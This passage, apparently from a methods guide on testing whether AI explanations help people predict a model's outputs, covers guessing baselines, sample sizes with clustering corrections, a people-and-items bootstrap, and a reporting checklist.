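Clayton also suggested that a forecast has value only if it improves on knowledge of the local climate, which people ought to have already. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot every day already knows its usual answers, so they learn nothing from an explanation that covers only those. A newcomer would learn something from the same explanation.

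A test with a practice phase can report the gain over both untrained people and the best constant answer. In the photograph study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, trained workers named the program's exact answer 51.11% of the time, a normalised gain of 38% over untrained workers and 29% over the best constant answer to each question. The first gain measures everything the workers learned, and the second measures what they knew beyond the program's usual answers. A balanced item set allows only the second kind of claim, because knowing the usual answers doesn't help on it.

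### How certain the gain is

A significance test against 50% shows little when a guessing strategy can score much higher. Suppose participants give 100 independent responses and 84 are right. The 95% confidence interval, about 76% to 90%, excludes the scores from coin-tossing (50%) and the majority guess (71%), but includes those from the own-answer guess (78%) and the assume-correct guess (85%). The normalised gain over the own-answer guess is 27%, and its interval runs from about −11% to 54% even if the 78% is known exactly.

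Distinguishing 78% from 84% takes about 670 independent responses in each condition, assuming the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. It takes only about 350 responses if the baseline is a fixed rule whose score on the items is known exactly, such as the majority guess. Most studies can't detect differences as small as one percentage point, since distinguishing 84% from 85% would take about 20,000 responses per condition.

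Responses from the same person are not independent, since some people are better at the task than others. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard correction for data in clusters. The required number of responses is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where *m* is the number of responses per cluster and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between clusters. If each person answers 20 items and the ICC is 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The 670 responses become about 1,300, or 66 people in each condition instead of 34. If the ICC is 0.1, the study needs 98 people in each condition.

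Results from very small groups are too imprecise to show much. Baygin and colleagues calculate that when 7 out of 10 people are classified correctly, the 95% interval runs from 35% to 93%. Hase and Bansal collected more than 2,000 responses but split them between many conditions, so their intervals were still around ten points in each direction.

Scores depend on which items are sampled, as well as which people. If a researcher draws 20 random reviews for a classifier that is right 85% of the time, always guessing that it is correct will score 85% on average, but often below 77% or above 93%, so the baseline has to be calculated on the items that participants actually saw. If everyone answers the same 20 items, recruiting a thousand participants gives a very precise estimate of how people do on those items, but little information about how they would do on others.

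Resampling can take both kinds of variation into account. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), a study of a medical test, resamples its participants and not their individual recordings, because treating several recordings of one person as independent makes the intervals too narrow. For a prediction test, the researcher resamples people and items together:

1. Draw as many people as took part, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
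2. Draw the items in the same way.
3. Count each response once for every combination. If a person was drawn twice and an item three times, that person's response to that item counts six times.
4. Recalculate the participants' score, the baseline's score and the gain on this new set.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the gains is the confidence interval.

This is the pigeonhole bootstrap, which *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) describes along with its limits. No resampling method is exact when both people and items vary, so the interval is approximate, and it will be rough if there are only a few items.

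Recalculating the baseline on each resampled set matters because the participants and the baseline both do better when a set happens to contain many easy reviews, so the difference between them changes much less than either score. Comparing two separate intervals ignores this and makes the gain look more uncertain than it is. The same applies when comparing predictions that the same people make with and without explanations.

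### A reporting checklist

Baygin and colleagues provide a general checklist of 13 items for reporting machine-learning scores. A report on a prediction test should at least include:

- the number of people, the number of items and the number of responses per person
- how often the target model gave each output on the test items, and how often it was right
- what participants were told or could learn about those rates
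- the score of each relevant guessing strategy on exactly the items that participants saw
- how often people's own answers matched the model's outputs, and whether the same people or a separate group gave them
- the raw scores with and without explanations, before any normalising
- separate scores for the items that the model got right and wrong, and in counterfactual tests for the items on which its answer changed and stayed the same
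- every gain with its baseline named, and a confidence interval that allows for differences between both people and items
- which baseline and which comparison the researchers chose before they saw the results
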